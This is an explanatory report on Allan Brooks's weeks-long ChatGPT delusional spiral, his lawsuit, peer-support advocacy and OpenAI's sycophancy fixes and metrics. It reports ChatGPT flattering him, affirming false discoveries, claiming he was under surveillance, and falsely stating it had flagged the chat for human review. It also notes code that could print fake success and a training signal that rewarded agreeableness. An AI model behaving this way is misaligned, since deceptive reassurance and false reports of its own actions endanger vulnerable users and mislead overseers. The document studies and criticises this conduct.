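# Allan Brooks's campaign against chatbot sycophancy and his lawsuit against OpenAI

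## What happened in May 2025 and what the transcript shows

Allan Brooks is a Canadian former corporate recruiter from Cobourg, Ontario, who campaigns against chatbot sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate. In May 2025 he spent almost three weeks convinced that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. The idea grew out of a conversation with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which kept assuring him that the discovery was real when it was not. Brooks later gave the record of the conversation to The New York Times, helped start a support group, and sued OpenAI in California in November 2025.

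Accounts of his case often use two other terms, "delusional spiral" and "AI psychosis". A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a chatbot's replies help a user become increasingly certain of a false belief. According to researchers interviewed by Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, a spiral develops when a person brings a grandiose or paranoid idea and the model affirms it and helps build on it, without the pushback a friend or therapist would give. "AI psychosis" is the popular label for delusions that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. It is not a clinical diagnosis, as Brooks's lawyers acknowledge in Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint*, the court filing that sets out his case.

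### From pi to codebreaking

By May 2025, Brooks had used ChatGPT for about two years, mostly for emails and recipes, and once to ask whether his dog would survive eating shepherd's pie. Kashmir Hill, the Times reporter who later covered his case, said on the podcast The Jordan Harbinger Show that many people who fall into spirals first come to rely on the chatbot because it is useful for ordinary things.

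Milton's (2026) Toronto Life feature, *Man vs. Machine*, gives the fullest chronology. On 6 May, Brooks watched a video about pi with his son, and that night he asked ChatGPT about the number. ChatGPT's first explanation was ordinary and correct. Then Brooks remarked that mathematics looked to him like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called the remark incredibly insightful. He wondered whether numbers might change over time. Thirty-six messages after his first question about pi, ChatGPT told him he had "pierced the veil".

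GPT-4o generated these replies. About a week earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made the model especially flattering. In April, the company had also expanded ChatGPT's memory so that replies could draw on a user's past chats.

By 8 May ChatGPT was describing the theory as worth a patent. According to Futurism, a technology news site that summarised the Times investigation, "temporal math" was too close to an existing field called temporal logic, so Brooks asked ChatGPT for help with a name and they settled on "chronoarithmics". When Brooks later mistyped it as "chromoarithmics", ChatGPT adopted the new spelling.

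Brooks asked what else the mathematics could do, and ChatGPT suggested cryptography and a paid subscription. Within days its replies had moved from toy puzzles to claims that he had broken the encryption that protects banks and governments and ought to warn somebody. On 15 May he wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and other bodies, attaching disclosure documents that ChatGPT had drafted. He also messaged cryptographers on LinkedIn, where he had listed himself as an independent researcher at ChatGPT's suggestion. In Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), he said he became "that sort of mad scientist phoning people like in the movies".

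Almost nobody answered Brooks's first round of letters. On 17 May ChatGPT told him that at least one national security agency was probably watching him, and he began checking the street before he left the house. The next day he asked whether ChatGPT was self-aware, and it gave a long, ambiguous answer that was close to yes. Later, ChatGPT said it had used chronoarithmics to decode a message from aliens in radio signals, and Brooks sent a second round of letters, this time to astronomers.

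### Why the encryption claim proved nothing

Brooks kept asking ChatGPT for proof, and it kept giving him responses that looked like proof. The encryption claim is the best one to examine because a real result of that kind is so easy to verify.

On 13 May ChatGPT told Brooks that he had "cracked 1024-bit keys". Keys of that size usually belong to RSA, a long-established encryption system. The public part of an RSA key is a number, here about 300 digits long, made by multiplying two secret primes. Recovering the primes from that number is extremely hard, but checking a proposed answer takes one multiplication. A claim to have broken RSA can therefore be tested without judging the theory behind it. Someone else makes a key, keeps the primes and gives the challenger only the public number. If the challenger finds the two primes, the key is broken.

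In Brooks's case, ChatGPT alone chose the problem, wrote the code, interpreted the output and announced the success. Brooks had no training in computer science and, as Milton reports, did not know what the code was doing. A real success and a false one therefore looked the same to him. A program can print that it has recovered a key because it has, but also because the key was in the program from the start or because one line prints a success message regardless of the result. A chatbot can also describe a successful run when no program ran.

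Meanwhile, Brooks was telling cryptographers that his system had also broken standardised post-quantum algorithms, a newer family designed to withstand quantum computers. These rest on different mathematics from RSA, so breaking one would not break the other. A discovery that defeated both, made in about a week through a conversation about circles, should have required much stronger evidence than the first claim, but Brooks still had only ChatGPT's statements to support it.

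That same day, 13 May, Brooks asked whether the whole thing might be role play. ChatGPT replied that if this were only a storytelling engine, he would not be debugging syntax late into the night. But his debugging was not evidence that the theory was sound, since code based on an empty theory is just as tedious to debug.

The other "proofs" had the same flaw. Before the cryptography work, ChatGPT had applied chronoarithmics to the knapsack problem, a standard exercise in choosing the items with the greatest total value under a weight limit. It suggested that the weights and values could change over time, but that makes it a different problem, and an answer to it does not solve the original. Brooks also showed screenshots to four friends, who were enthusiastic. According to Hill, they trusted the theory because ChatGPT had endorsed it, so their confidence was not independent support. Tech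 Justice Law Project says ChatGPT told Brooks that people were not responding because the discoveries were so serious. On that reasoning, the lack of a reply from the National Security Agency confirmed the theory, just as a reply would have.

An outsider could check Brooks's answers only once, when a cryptographer wrote back and sent him puzzles to crack. Milton doesn't report whether Brooks solved them, only that the cryptographer then stopped replying.

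### More than fifty reality checks

The transcript makes it hard to see Brooks as credulous, because he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. Early on, he asked for an honest opinion and whether he sounded crazy or delusional. ChatGPT replied, "Not even remotely crazy," and said he was asking questions at the edge of human understanding. When he pointed out that he had never finished high school, ChatGPT brought up Leonardo da Vinci.

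On 19 May, Brooks told ChatGPT that his brother thought he was having some sort of mania. ChatGPT answered with an essay, with headings, on why the brother was mistaken. One of its reasons was that Brooks had asked for peer review, verification and expert opinion. It treated his doubts as evidence that he was sane, and therefore that the theory was sound, although no expert had verified anything.

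Asking the chatbot again whether the story was real never helped, because a language model produces each reply from the text that comes before it, and by the second week that text was a very long story about a lone genius. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, compared chatbots in the Times investigation to improvisers who keep adding to a scene. On this account, asking whether the story was real mostly led the chatbot to continue it. Fifty reassurances from one conversation are therefore closer to one opinion than to fifty, and Brooks had supplied a good part of that opinion himself.

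### Two questions to Gemini

Brooks twice sought an outside opinion from Gemini, Google's chatbot. Popular accounts usually leave out the first time.

Around 17 May, when he was frightened about surveillance, Brooks put his theories to Gemini. It answered that, if chronoarithmics were viable, he would be a modern Einstein with an almost unprecedented mind. The answer didn't address whether the theory worked, so it didn't help Brooks, who was looking for a reason to stop. He took it back to ChatGPT, which agreed with it.

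On 24 May he opened a new Gemini chat. He had realised that his earlier prompts were leading, so this time he described a hypothetical case in which someone had built a mathematical framework with ChatGPT that seemed to solve hard knapsack problems with historic efficiency. He asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the odds of a real discovery at "extremely low (approaching 0%)" and added that a chatbot in that position was more likely to be mirroring its user's excitement. When Brooks asked about the benchmarks that ChatGPT said it had passed, Gemini told him that those were probably invented too. He then spent half an hour pasting each chatbot's messages into the other until ChatGPT conceded.

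The contrast fits the rest of the record, but this was not a controlled experiment. The prompts differed in content as well as wording, since the first was an invitation to imagine that the theory was true and the second was a request for the chance that it was false. A chatbot can also answer the same prompt differently on different days. Nor does the contrast establish that Gemini was more cautious than ChatGPT. When researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London later simulated a delusional user, Gemini was among the chatbots that encouraged the delusions, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*.

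### The apology and the false report

When Brooks confronted it, ChatGPT apologised at length. It produced documents with titles such as "gaslighting log", and told him that it had reinforced a narrative and failed to break the loop. By then Brooks was angry and certain that he had been deceived, and ChatGPT agreed with him, just as it had earlier agreed that he was a genius. Its confession is weak evidence of how the system works or what OpenAI knew, because it came from the same process as the flattery.

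Brooks then told ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now", and later that it had submitted multiple critical flags and that the session was marked for human review as a high-severity incident. None of this was true. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who read the full record, explains that ChatGPT cannot trigger a human review or see whether an automatic system has flagged a chat. The replies were so insistent that Adler, who had spent four years at the company, wondered whether it had added the feature since he left. He asked OpenAI, which confirmed that it had not, as Nolan reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (2025). Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's human support staff.

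This false claim did a different kind of harm from the mathematical ones, because someone who believes a safety team already has his case has less reason to look for help elsewhere.

Sources disagree about how long the episode lasted. Milton calls it a 19-day exchange, Futurism gives 21 days, and the amended complaint uses both 21 days and four weeks. The dates of the spiral itself, 6 May to 24 May, support 19 days, counting both ends. A 21-day conversation would have run to 26 May and a four-week one to 2 June, and Brooks may well have gone on arguing with ChatGPT after the 24th. The usual figure of 300 hours also looks rough. Over 19 days it comes to nearly 16 hours a day, while Milton and the complaint both say only that he was spending more than ten hours a day.

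### The New York Times investigation

Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman published *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens.* in The New York Times on 8 August 2025. Brooks had given them an export of his ChatGPT history. They went through the roughly 3,000 pages that began with a discussion of pi and showed portions to specialists in AI and in human behaviour.

One of these was Terence Tao, among the best-known living mathematicians. According to a summary of a Galaxy Brain podcast episode with Hill as a guest, Tao found the mathematical claims nonsensical. He told the Times that a language model asked for code to verify something will often take the easiest route and cheat. The encryption "proof" has this weakness.

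Hill and Freedman then gave parts of the conversation to two other chatbots, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and had them continue it. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, regardless of where in the conversation they started. Gemini had rejected the theory when Brooks described it neutrally in a fresh chat, but it went along with the theory when continuing the long conversation. This suggests that the accumulated text was a large part of the problem, and that the case was not just a quirk of GPT-4o. It doesn't rule out that GPT-4o was also at fault, since ChatGPT had helped write the conversation that the other two continued.

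Specialists disagreed about Brooks's mental health. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. But Hill said on The Jordan Harbinger Show that his therapist told her Brooks does not have a mental illness. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, who reviewed several such cases for a psychiatry podcast, also reported no psychiatric history.

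These views are closer than they sound, because a person can have an acute episode without a lasting illness. Vasan worked from the record of those weeks without examining Brooks, while the therapist saw him only after the episode was over. Neither view settles the cause. Brooks was sleeping badly, barely eating and smoking a lot of cannabis, which can bring on psychosis. Some of that was plausibly a result of the spiral, since he smoked to calm his nerves while he waited for replies, and ChatGPT talked him through meditation sessions on the drug. The transcript can show the order of events, but not how Brooks would have fared in May without ChatGPT or without the cannabis.

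### Adler's count

Adler measured the flattery in ChatGPT's replies. With Brooks's permission, he read the whole transcript, which was over a million words long, and published an analysis on his own site in October 2025. He ran the replies through a set of classifiers, programs that label text automatically. OpenAI had developed these with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and made them public earlier that year, as Landymore notes in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*.

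His best-known figures come from a single conversation titled "Chronoarithmic Time Travel", which has more than 200 replies from ChatGPT. The classifiers marked 90.9% of them as affirming the user's uniqueness, 85.9% as showing unwavering agreement, 83.2% as over-validating him and 81.8% as constantly positive.

News reports have tended to present these figures, wrongly, as rates for the whole three weeks. Adler notes in his caption that the rate varies by conversation. The labels also don't measure whether the mathematics was correct, so the classifier for unwavering agreement would flag a tutor who kept agreeing with a pupil's correct answers. The 85.9% is damning because Brooks was wrong, a fact the classifier does not measure. The four figures have no baseline from ordinary chats, so it is hard to say how unusual they are. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*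 (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) applies automated labels to a larger set of such conversations and advises caution about exact proportions because the labelling makes mistakes.

With rates this high, a fair number of classification mistakes would not change the overall finding. It is less clear what OpenAI could have done with the flags. Adler told Nolan that the company had classifiers able to detect the over-validation but that their signal was disconnected from the rest of its safety system. Landymore writes more cautiously that OpenAI seemingly was not using the tools, or at least had not said that it was. Milton goes furthest, concluding that OpenAI had everything it needed to prevent the spiral, but Adler's numbers don't support that claim. They show that a tool OpenAI had already built would have flagged most of the replies in one long conversation. To prevent the spiral, someone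 would also have had to decide what ChatGPT should do when replies were flagged, and nobody knows whether Brooks would have listened.

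## What Brooks argues and his work with the Human Line Project

Brooks blames the product and rejects the idea that only unusual people are at risk. In Mach's *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI* (2025), he called the people suing alongside him "a really broad demographic of victims", with different ages, incomes and backgrounds. He also said that companies like OpenAI "avoid accountability by pretending to self-regulate" without taking meaningful action. He wants outsiders to check his own case, and told Milton, "I think the whole world should read my entire chat," which he called a diary of his unravelling.

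His own experience is good support for blaming the product. He had no known psychiatric history, had used the chatbot normally for two years, and kept looking for second opinions during the spiral, which is more than most users would do. He still ended up warning the National Security Agency, so advice to be careful with chatbots isn't much of a safeguard.

The range of victims is weaker evidence. Lawyers chose which cases to file, and people who differ in age and income may still have something else in common, such as isolation or lack of sleep. Some people who spiral were already ill. Milton describes a member of Brooks's support group who had developed post-traumatic stress disorder years earlier. But Brooks's argument doesn't require everyone to be equally at risk. A maker can be at fault for a danger that affects only a few customers if it could have foreseen the danger and reduced it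 cheaply.

The record on self-regulation is mixed. A week before Brooks asked about pi, OpenAI had withdrawn an especially flattering update without a regulator forcing it to, though users had already complained in public. The version that remained still told Brooks he was a genius. When he later complained to OpenAI, a support employee replied that his case showed "a critical failure in the safeguards". Milton writes that Brooks decided to sue when he read that reply.

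The transcript is Brooks's most useful contribution to the debate because reporters and Adler could read it and reach their own conclusions without relying on his memory. But Brooks sometimes reads too much into it. In The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, he recalls ChatGPT telling him that keeping the user engaged was its "number one priority". That statement was part of ChatGPT's apology, and such an apology is weak evidence of what OpenAI wants.

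### AI as asbestos

Brooks objects to more than chatbots' flattery. Milton reports that he compares AI to asbestos, a comparison he takes from Cory Doctorow, a technology writer and activist. Builders once treated asbestos as a wonder material and later had to tear it out, and Brooks expects that people will have to remove AI from across the internet in the same way.

This is a much bigger claim than the one about sycophancy. A company might train flattery out of a chatbot and keep the rest of the product, whereas asbestos was dangerous in itself and had to be removed. Brooks's lawsuit fits the smaller claim, since he asks for design changes and warnings on the assumption that OpenAI could make ChatGPT safer. Gemini, another language model, also gave Brooks the answer that ended his spiral, which makes it harder to argue that the whole technology should go.

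It isn't clear how literally Brooks means the comparison. Milton paraphrases it, then adds that Brooks is fighting the idea that language models are more than a form of entertainment. That addition is Milton's own, and it goes too far, because ChatGPT had been useful to Brooks at work for years. The Hustle says Brooks has largely stopped using AI, but that is a personal choice after a bad experience and doesn't show what he thinks others should do.

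Étienne Brisson, who runs the Human Line Project, takes a position in between. He told Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, that the problem is these models doing "everything at once". That would help explain how a question about circles could turn into codebreaking in the same chat. His objection applies to general-purpose chatbots, but not to a language model built for one narrow job.

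### How the Project began and how Brooks joined

In March 2025 a relative of Brisson's was using ChatGPT to write a book, and within days he came to believe that the chatbot was conscious and capable of love. He wanted help marketing the discovery from Brisson, then 25, who was running small businesses in Trois-Rivières, Quebec. Soon afterwards the relative spent three weeks in a psychiatric hospital. Brisson said the relative had no history of mental illness.

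Patriquin (2025) reports in *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* that Brisson looked for similar cases by sending questionnaires to more than 100 people who had posted about AI delusions, mostly on Reddit. Ten replied in the first week, and six of those described a hospitalisation or a death. Brisson launched the Human Line Project at the end of March.

Benjamin Dorey, a 22-year-old whom Brisson had mentored in business, became vice-president. The two men put in $65,000 of their savings and expected to spend another $350,000 over the following year. By November 2025 the Project had about 15 employees and volunteers, who referred people to counsellors, lawyers and journalists and shared data with academics.

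Brooks became involved with the Human Line Project through Reddit. After his spiral, he posted warnings in AI forums, and Brisson sent him a questionnaire. Brooks told Patriquin that Brisson was the first person he had talked to who knew exactly what he meant.

Brisson launched the Human Line Project more than a month before Brooks asked ChatGPT about pi, although some accounts call Brooks a founder. Harrison Dupré, in *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*, dates the launch to the summer, but Patriquin and The Hustle both give March. Brooks did help found the peer group, also called the Spiral Support Group, which came later. "It started with four of us," he told Harrison Dupré. The Project now manages the group, which is probably why some accounts confuse their histories.

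Brooks became the Project's first employee in September 2025, according to Patriquin, or in October, according to The Hustle, which gives his title as chief community officer. He oversees the moderators. He resigned from his recruiting job at the end of the year to do this work full time.

### How the support works

The group outgrew its Reddit chat and moved to Discord, which supports many separate text and voice channels. At first it was easy to join, and people in the middle of a spiral posted long messages, often AI-written, about their discoveries or argued with other members that the discoveries were real. Moderators now meet each applicant on a video call before letting them in.

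A new member then writes an introduction and can read everyone else's. Harrison Dupré reports that newcomers quickly see how closely their stories match. This may help because someone who believes a chatbot has singled him out will find that harder to believe after reading about dozens of others whom a chatbot singled out in much the same words.

Members include people who have spiralled and the friends and family of people who have. The moderators gave families their own channels because someone in the middle of a divorce may not want to read a stranger's fond memories of a chatbot. Most channels are still open to everyone, and the two groups share a weekly video call. One former spiraller, who goes by James, told Michigan Public that contact with families lets him see where his own spiral could have led.

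If a member relapses, the moderators contact him and tell him he can come back. The Hustle reports that members are online around the clock, so someone tempted to open a chatbot can talk to a person instead. The group holds four video meetings a week, with about 20 people attending. Supporters use an approach to psychosis called LEAP, which The Hustle spells out as learn, empathise, agree and partner.

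James values the group because people disagree with him and don't answer at once. A server where somebody always answers is in some tension with that, because it is more like the chatbot he was trying to leave, though the people on it can still say no.

Harrison Dupré reported that the group had around two dozen active members in July 2025. Milton reported 60 within two months of Brisson's first contact with Brooks, and more than 200 by January 2026. The Hustle reported about 400 for mid-2026, but Michigan Public still gave around 200 in an article updated that August. The larger number may come from a newer or looser count. The membership includes relatives and a few clinicians and researchers, so neither number measures how many people chatbots have harmed.

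### Whether peer support helps

So far, the evidence that the group helps people is testimony. Chad Nicholls, a software engineer, spent months believing that he and ChatGPT were training other AI models to feel empathy, and he listened to it through an earpiece for much of the day. When he saw Brooks on CNN, he noticed that ChatGPT had made very similar claims to both of them. He wrote to Brooks, who added him to the group. Moderators told Harrison Dupré that the group had helped several other people out of delusions too.

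Brisson and Brooks both say they have most success with people who have already begun to doubt. This makes the successes hard to interpret, since those people might have recovered without the group, as Brooks did before it existed. To find out what the group adds, researchers would have to follow similar people who did and didn't join, and the moderators don't describe anything close to that.

The kind of delusion also seems to matter, because a spiritual claim usually can't be disproved by a test the way a mathematical one can. "How can you tell someone that they're wrong?" Brooks asked Harrison Dupré. His own story doesn't persuade everyone either. He says that for every email like the one from Nicholls, he gets another from somebody in a spiral who insists that Brooks really was onto something.

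The moderators don't offer the group as therapy. For relatives, its benefit is simpler. One woman whose mother has grown close to a chatbot told Michigan Public that she no longer has to wonder whether her husband and friends are tired of hearing about it. Such testimony deserves more trust than claims that the group shortened a delusion, because people are much better at judging whether they feel less alone.

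### Advocacy in 2026

Brooks advocates mostly by telling his story to journalists. Brisson half-jokingly calls him the Project's "spiral-breaker" because so many people have recognised themselves in the coverage. Brooks makes his most detailed demands of OpenAI in his lawsuit.

Brisson testified on 26 January 2026 before the Canadian House of Commons ethics committee, which was studying AI and its regulation. Adler testified in the same session, but Brooks was not a witness. Harrison Dupré reports that the Project has also talked with lawmakers in the United States.

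Brisson made the same complaint about self-regulation as Brooks, according to the House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2026). He wanted companies to study a model's effects before launching it, as drug makers do, and said they could take a harmful model off the market. He also asked for research funding. When a member asked how Canada should hold companies responsible for emotional manipulation, he pointed first to American lawsuits, arguing that tobacco companies responded only once it "started hurting their pockets".

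The comparison with drugs is hard to apply. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 users would average fewer than one such person a week, and the researchers still wouldn't know whether the chatbot had caused the signs. A useful trial would have to be very large, and the company would have to repeat it whenever it changed the model.

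Adler's evidence suggests that a cheaper way to start is to test the chatbot for bad behaviour, without waiting for a rare illness to appear in a user. He told the committee that OpenAI hadn't tested whether ChatGPT simply reinforced what users said, although he had run such tests for less than a dollar. A short test might have caught the flattery, which began on Brooks's first evening, but it could miss how far the replies escalate over days of conversation.

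### Self-selected cases, lawyers and a salary

The Project had documented more than 240 cases by November 2025. In January, Brisson told the committee of 300 cases, including 82 hospitalisations and a dozen deaths. By June, Mills Rodrigo reported almost 450 stories from 31 countries.

These numbers can't be used to estimate how common such harm is among chatbot users. People send in their stories, or staff find them by searching forums, and someone whose chats did no harm has no reason to fill in a questionnaire. Six of the Project's first ten replies involved a hospitalisation or a death. By January the share was at most 94 in 300, or about 31%. Chatbots are unlikely to have become half as dangerous in ten months, and the share fell because the Project was hearing from different people.

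Brisson also made claims to the committee that a questionnaire can't establish. He spoke of 300 "cases of psychosis", while Harrison Dupré describes the collection as individual claims of harm, ranging from psychological distress and financial ruin to death. The English text of his evidence refers to a dozen deaths and then, a few sentences later, to "dozens". In it he also seems to credit the figures to OpenAI, although the Project itself counted the deaths and hospitalisations.

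The Project's chat logs are useful even though they are self-selected. Drug regulators collect voluntary reports of side effects to spot problems, then use other studies to measure them. The logs can serve the same purpose, and Stanford researchers have already drawn on them. Brisson told Mills Rodrigo that only about 5% of the conversations began with someone looking for therapy. Mills Rodrigo rightly cautions about selection, but the figure is still a reason to doubt that chatbots are risky only for people who use them as therapists.

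The Project hopes to change companies through the courts, which gives it a reason to look for harm and to count it generously. Brisson told The Hustle that his first reaction to his relative's case was "this is the next mass tort", meaning a wave of similar injury claims against the same companies. Patriquin lists Brooks among the people whom the Project referred to Meetali Jain, now one of Brooks's lawyers, though Jain told Mach that Brooks had approached her himself. Brooks's claim for damages and his job both depend on people accepting his account of what caused the harm.

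Brooks had decided to sue, posted his warnings and given his transcript to The New York Times before the Project hired him, so his salary can't explain why he came to hold that view. It could make it harder for him to change his mind. Brisson and Dorey have put their own money into the Project, and in mid-2026 Brisson thought the proceeds of his earlier businesses would last about another year and a half.

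Brisson told Mills Rodrigo that people who blame the users are repeating what happened with cigarettes, when the people who were harmed were blamed first. This is a fair warning that blaming users can serve a company's interests, but the company may still be right about some of them. Brooks has a better answer in his own case because anyone who distrusts his motives can read what ChatGPT wrote, while outsiders have only the totals for most of the Project's other cases.

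## How OpenAI has responded and whether its changes work

OpenAI has said little about Brooks himself. It has responded mostly by changing ChatGPT, and it describes the changes at length on its website.

### Replies to Brooks and to reporters

OpenAI first answered Brooks's complaint with several automatic responses. A support employee then sent the email that made him decide to sue. According to Milton, the employee, who gave no surname, acknowledged the psychological impact and wrote that the case "goes beyond typical hallucinations or errors". The employee then referred to a "critical failure in the safeguards".

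This is the frankest thing OpenAI is known to have told Brooks, but the employee was responding to his description of events, not reporting the results of an investigation. Nothing in the passage Milton quotes suggests that anyone at OpenAI had read the transcript. Nolan reports that Adler found the support team's replies largely generic or misdirected. The team offered advice on personalisation settings and didn't pass the case to the company's Trust & Safety team. Brooks wrote more than once, so both accounts can be true. If they are, somebody at OpenAI recognised a serious safety failure and the case still didn't reach the people responsible for safety.

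When Nolan, reporting for Fortune, asked about Adler's findings in October 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the conversations were "with an earlier version of ChatGPT" and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. That is true, but it is relevant only to whether the same thing would happen again. In early 2026, OpenAI told Milton that Brooks's experience was "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and promised further improvements. OpenAI did not dispute what ChatGPT told Brooks or accept responsibility for it in either statement.

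### The April 2025 rollback

OpenAI had publicly admitted a problem with flattery before Brooks's spiral began. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April. By Sunday the 27th it could see that the model was sycophantic, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

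The cause was how OpenAI trains the model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, the training process scores them, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. The score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

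An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an accurate but unwelcome answer scores 8 on the main signal and 3 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the accurate answer scores higher, 7.0 to 6.6. If its share falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.0, and the model can learn to flatter even if nobody decided to reward flattery.

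In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its later, fuller account is more damaging because it shows how the update got through testing. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the standard test results looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. No pre-release check measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o "for a while". OpenAI promised to add such a check and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release.

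OpenAI published this account on 2 May, four days before Brooks asked about pi. By then ChatGPT was running the restored version, which OpenAI described as more balanced, so the faulty update can't explain his case. OpenAI also wrote that a chatbot's memory of a user can sometimes make sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Memory may matter more in Brooks's case, since OpenAI had expanded ChatGPT's memory only weeks earlier.

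### GPT-5 and the users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 4 August 2025, four days before The New York Times published its investigation, OpenAI conceded that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", though it called such cases rare. It also began showing reminders to take a break during long sessions. Later that month it released GPT-5, which it had designed to be less sycophantic.

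A second admission that month fits Brooks's case more closely, because he used ChatGPT in long daily sessions. OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on 26 August in response to what it called recent heartbreaking cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its safeguards work well in short conversations but can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. The company also planned to detect warning signs such as a user who feels invincible after going without sleep.

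The next week, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would add parental controls and send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

Many users did not want GPT-5. Milton describes virtual funerals members of a Reddit group held for their chatbot partners before it arrived. One petition to keep GPT-4o had almost 6,000 signatures (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, but some of its supporters then complained that the company was switching them to GPT-5 without telling them. OpenAI considered this a safeguard for conversations that became sensitive. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

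Milton calls this outrage the best evidence that GPT-5 worked. The outrage shows that users noticed a change in tone. But Brooks needed a chatbot that would tell him he was wrong, and a chatbot with a cooler tone can still agree with a false theory.

### What the October 2025 figures measure

OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October and published results on 27 October in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). News reports often conflate the figures, which measure different things and come from different judges.

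| Figure | What it measures | Comparison | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% of weekly users | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | None | OpenAI |
| 65% to 80% fewer | Replies in real use that fall short of OpenAI's guidelines | GPT-5 as of 15 August | OpenAI |
| 39% to 52% fewer | Undesired replies in difficult conversations | GPT-4o | Psychiatrists and psychologists |
| 27% to 92% | Replies that meet the guidelines in difficult mental health conversations | GPT-5 as of 15 August | Language models |

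Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* reports that the 0.07% came from a statistical sample of conversations and corresponds to about 560,000 people a week. It isn't a count of diagnoses or of people ChatGPT made ill, since some of these people would have had symptoms anyway.

OpenAI warns that rare events are hard to count. It puts the share of messages with these signs at 0.01%, or one in 10,000. At that rate, if an automatic labeller caught every real case but wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the other messages, about half of its flags would be wrong. The figure could also undercount cases like Brooks's, because OpenAI classes isolated delusions as a less severe signal than psychosis or mania, and someone cheerfully discussing a false theory of numbers may show no obvious sign of an emergency.

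OpenAI's best-known result is a 65% to 80% cut in poor replies across several kinds of conversation. The cut was 65% for conversations involving psychosis, mania and similar problems. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so a 65% cut could mean a fall from 10 poor replies in 100 to 3.5, or from 50 to 17.5. The comparison is with an earlier version of GPT-5, so it doesn't show how much safer ChatGPT had become since Brooks used GPT-4o.

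Clinicians compared more than 1,800 replies from the new GPT-5 and GPT-4o and found 39% fewer undesired replies from the new model in mental health conversations. The test cases were deliberately difficult, so undesired replies should be much rarer in ordinary use. Any two clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time, which is fair agreement on a hard question but leaves room for argument over individual replies. OpenAI says that more than 170 clinicians contributed to the work, but that number includes some who wrote model answers or gave general advice rather than rating replies.

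The rise from 27% to 92% looks like the largest improvement and is the hardest to interpret. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the model's safety report, explains that the company built the test around cases its existing models handled badly. Choosing questions this way lowers the old model's score. If a model fails each question in a set half the time and a tester keeps only the ones it has just failed, the same model will pass about half of them on a second attempt without any improvement. This effect probably doesn't account for the whole jump, but it makes the 27% a poor guide to how the August version usually behaved.

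All these measures concern how ChatGPT treats a user who seems unwell. OpenAI's published example is a frightened person who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, and in the improved reply ChatGPT gently tells him that this can't happen. Brooks's spiral began with a pleasant chat about circles, and a chatbot that responds well to the frightened user could still call an idle remark about pi incredibly insightful. The addendum also shows no gain in general accuracy. On a test of short factual questions, the new version gave false answers 52% of the time, compared with 49% for the old one.

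OpenAI also reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations, but it listed that result under self-harm and suicide, so it doesn't establish that the model resists a delusion for three weeks. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published on 14 May, describes further updates for risks that build up gradually, which are closer to what happened to Brooks. OpenAI has released newer models since October 2025, so the October scores can't be used to judge ChatGPT in late 2026.

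### What outsiders found

Adler has cautioned against relying on such disclosures. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu quotes his argument that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. For the October figures, OpenAI wrote the guidelines, chose the cases and decided which results to release. The figures could still be accurate, and publishing them let outsiders see how common the problem might be.

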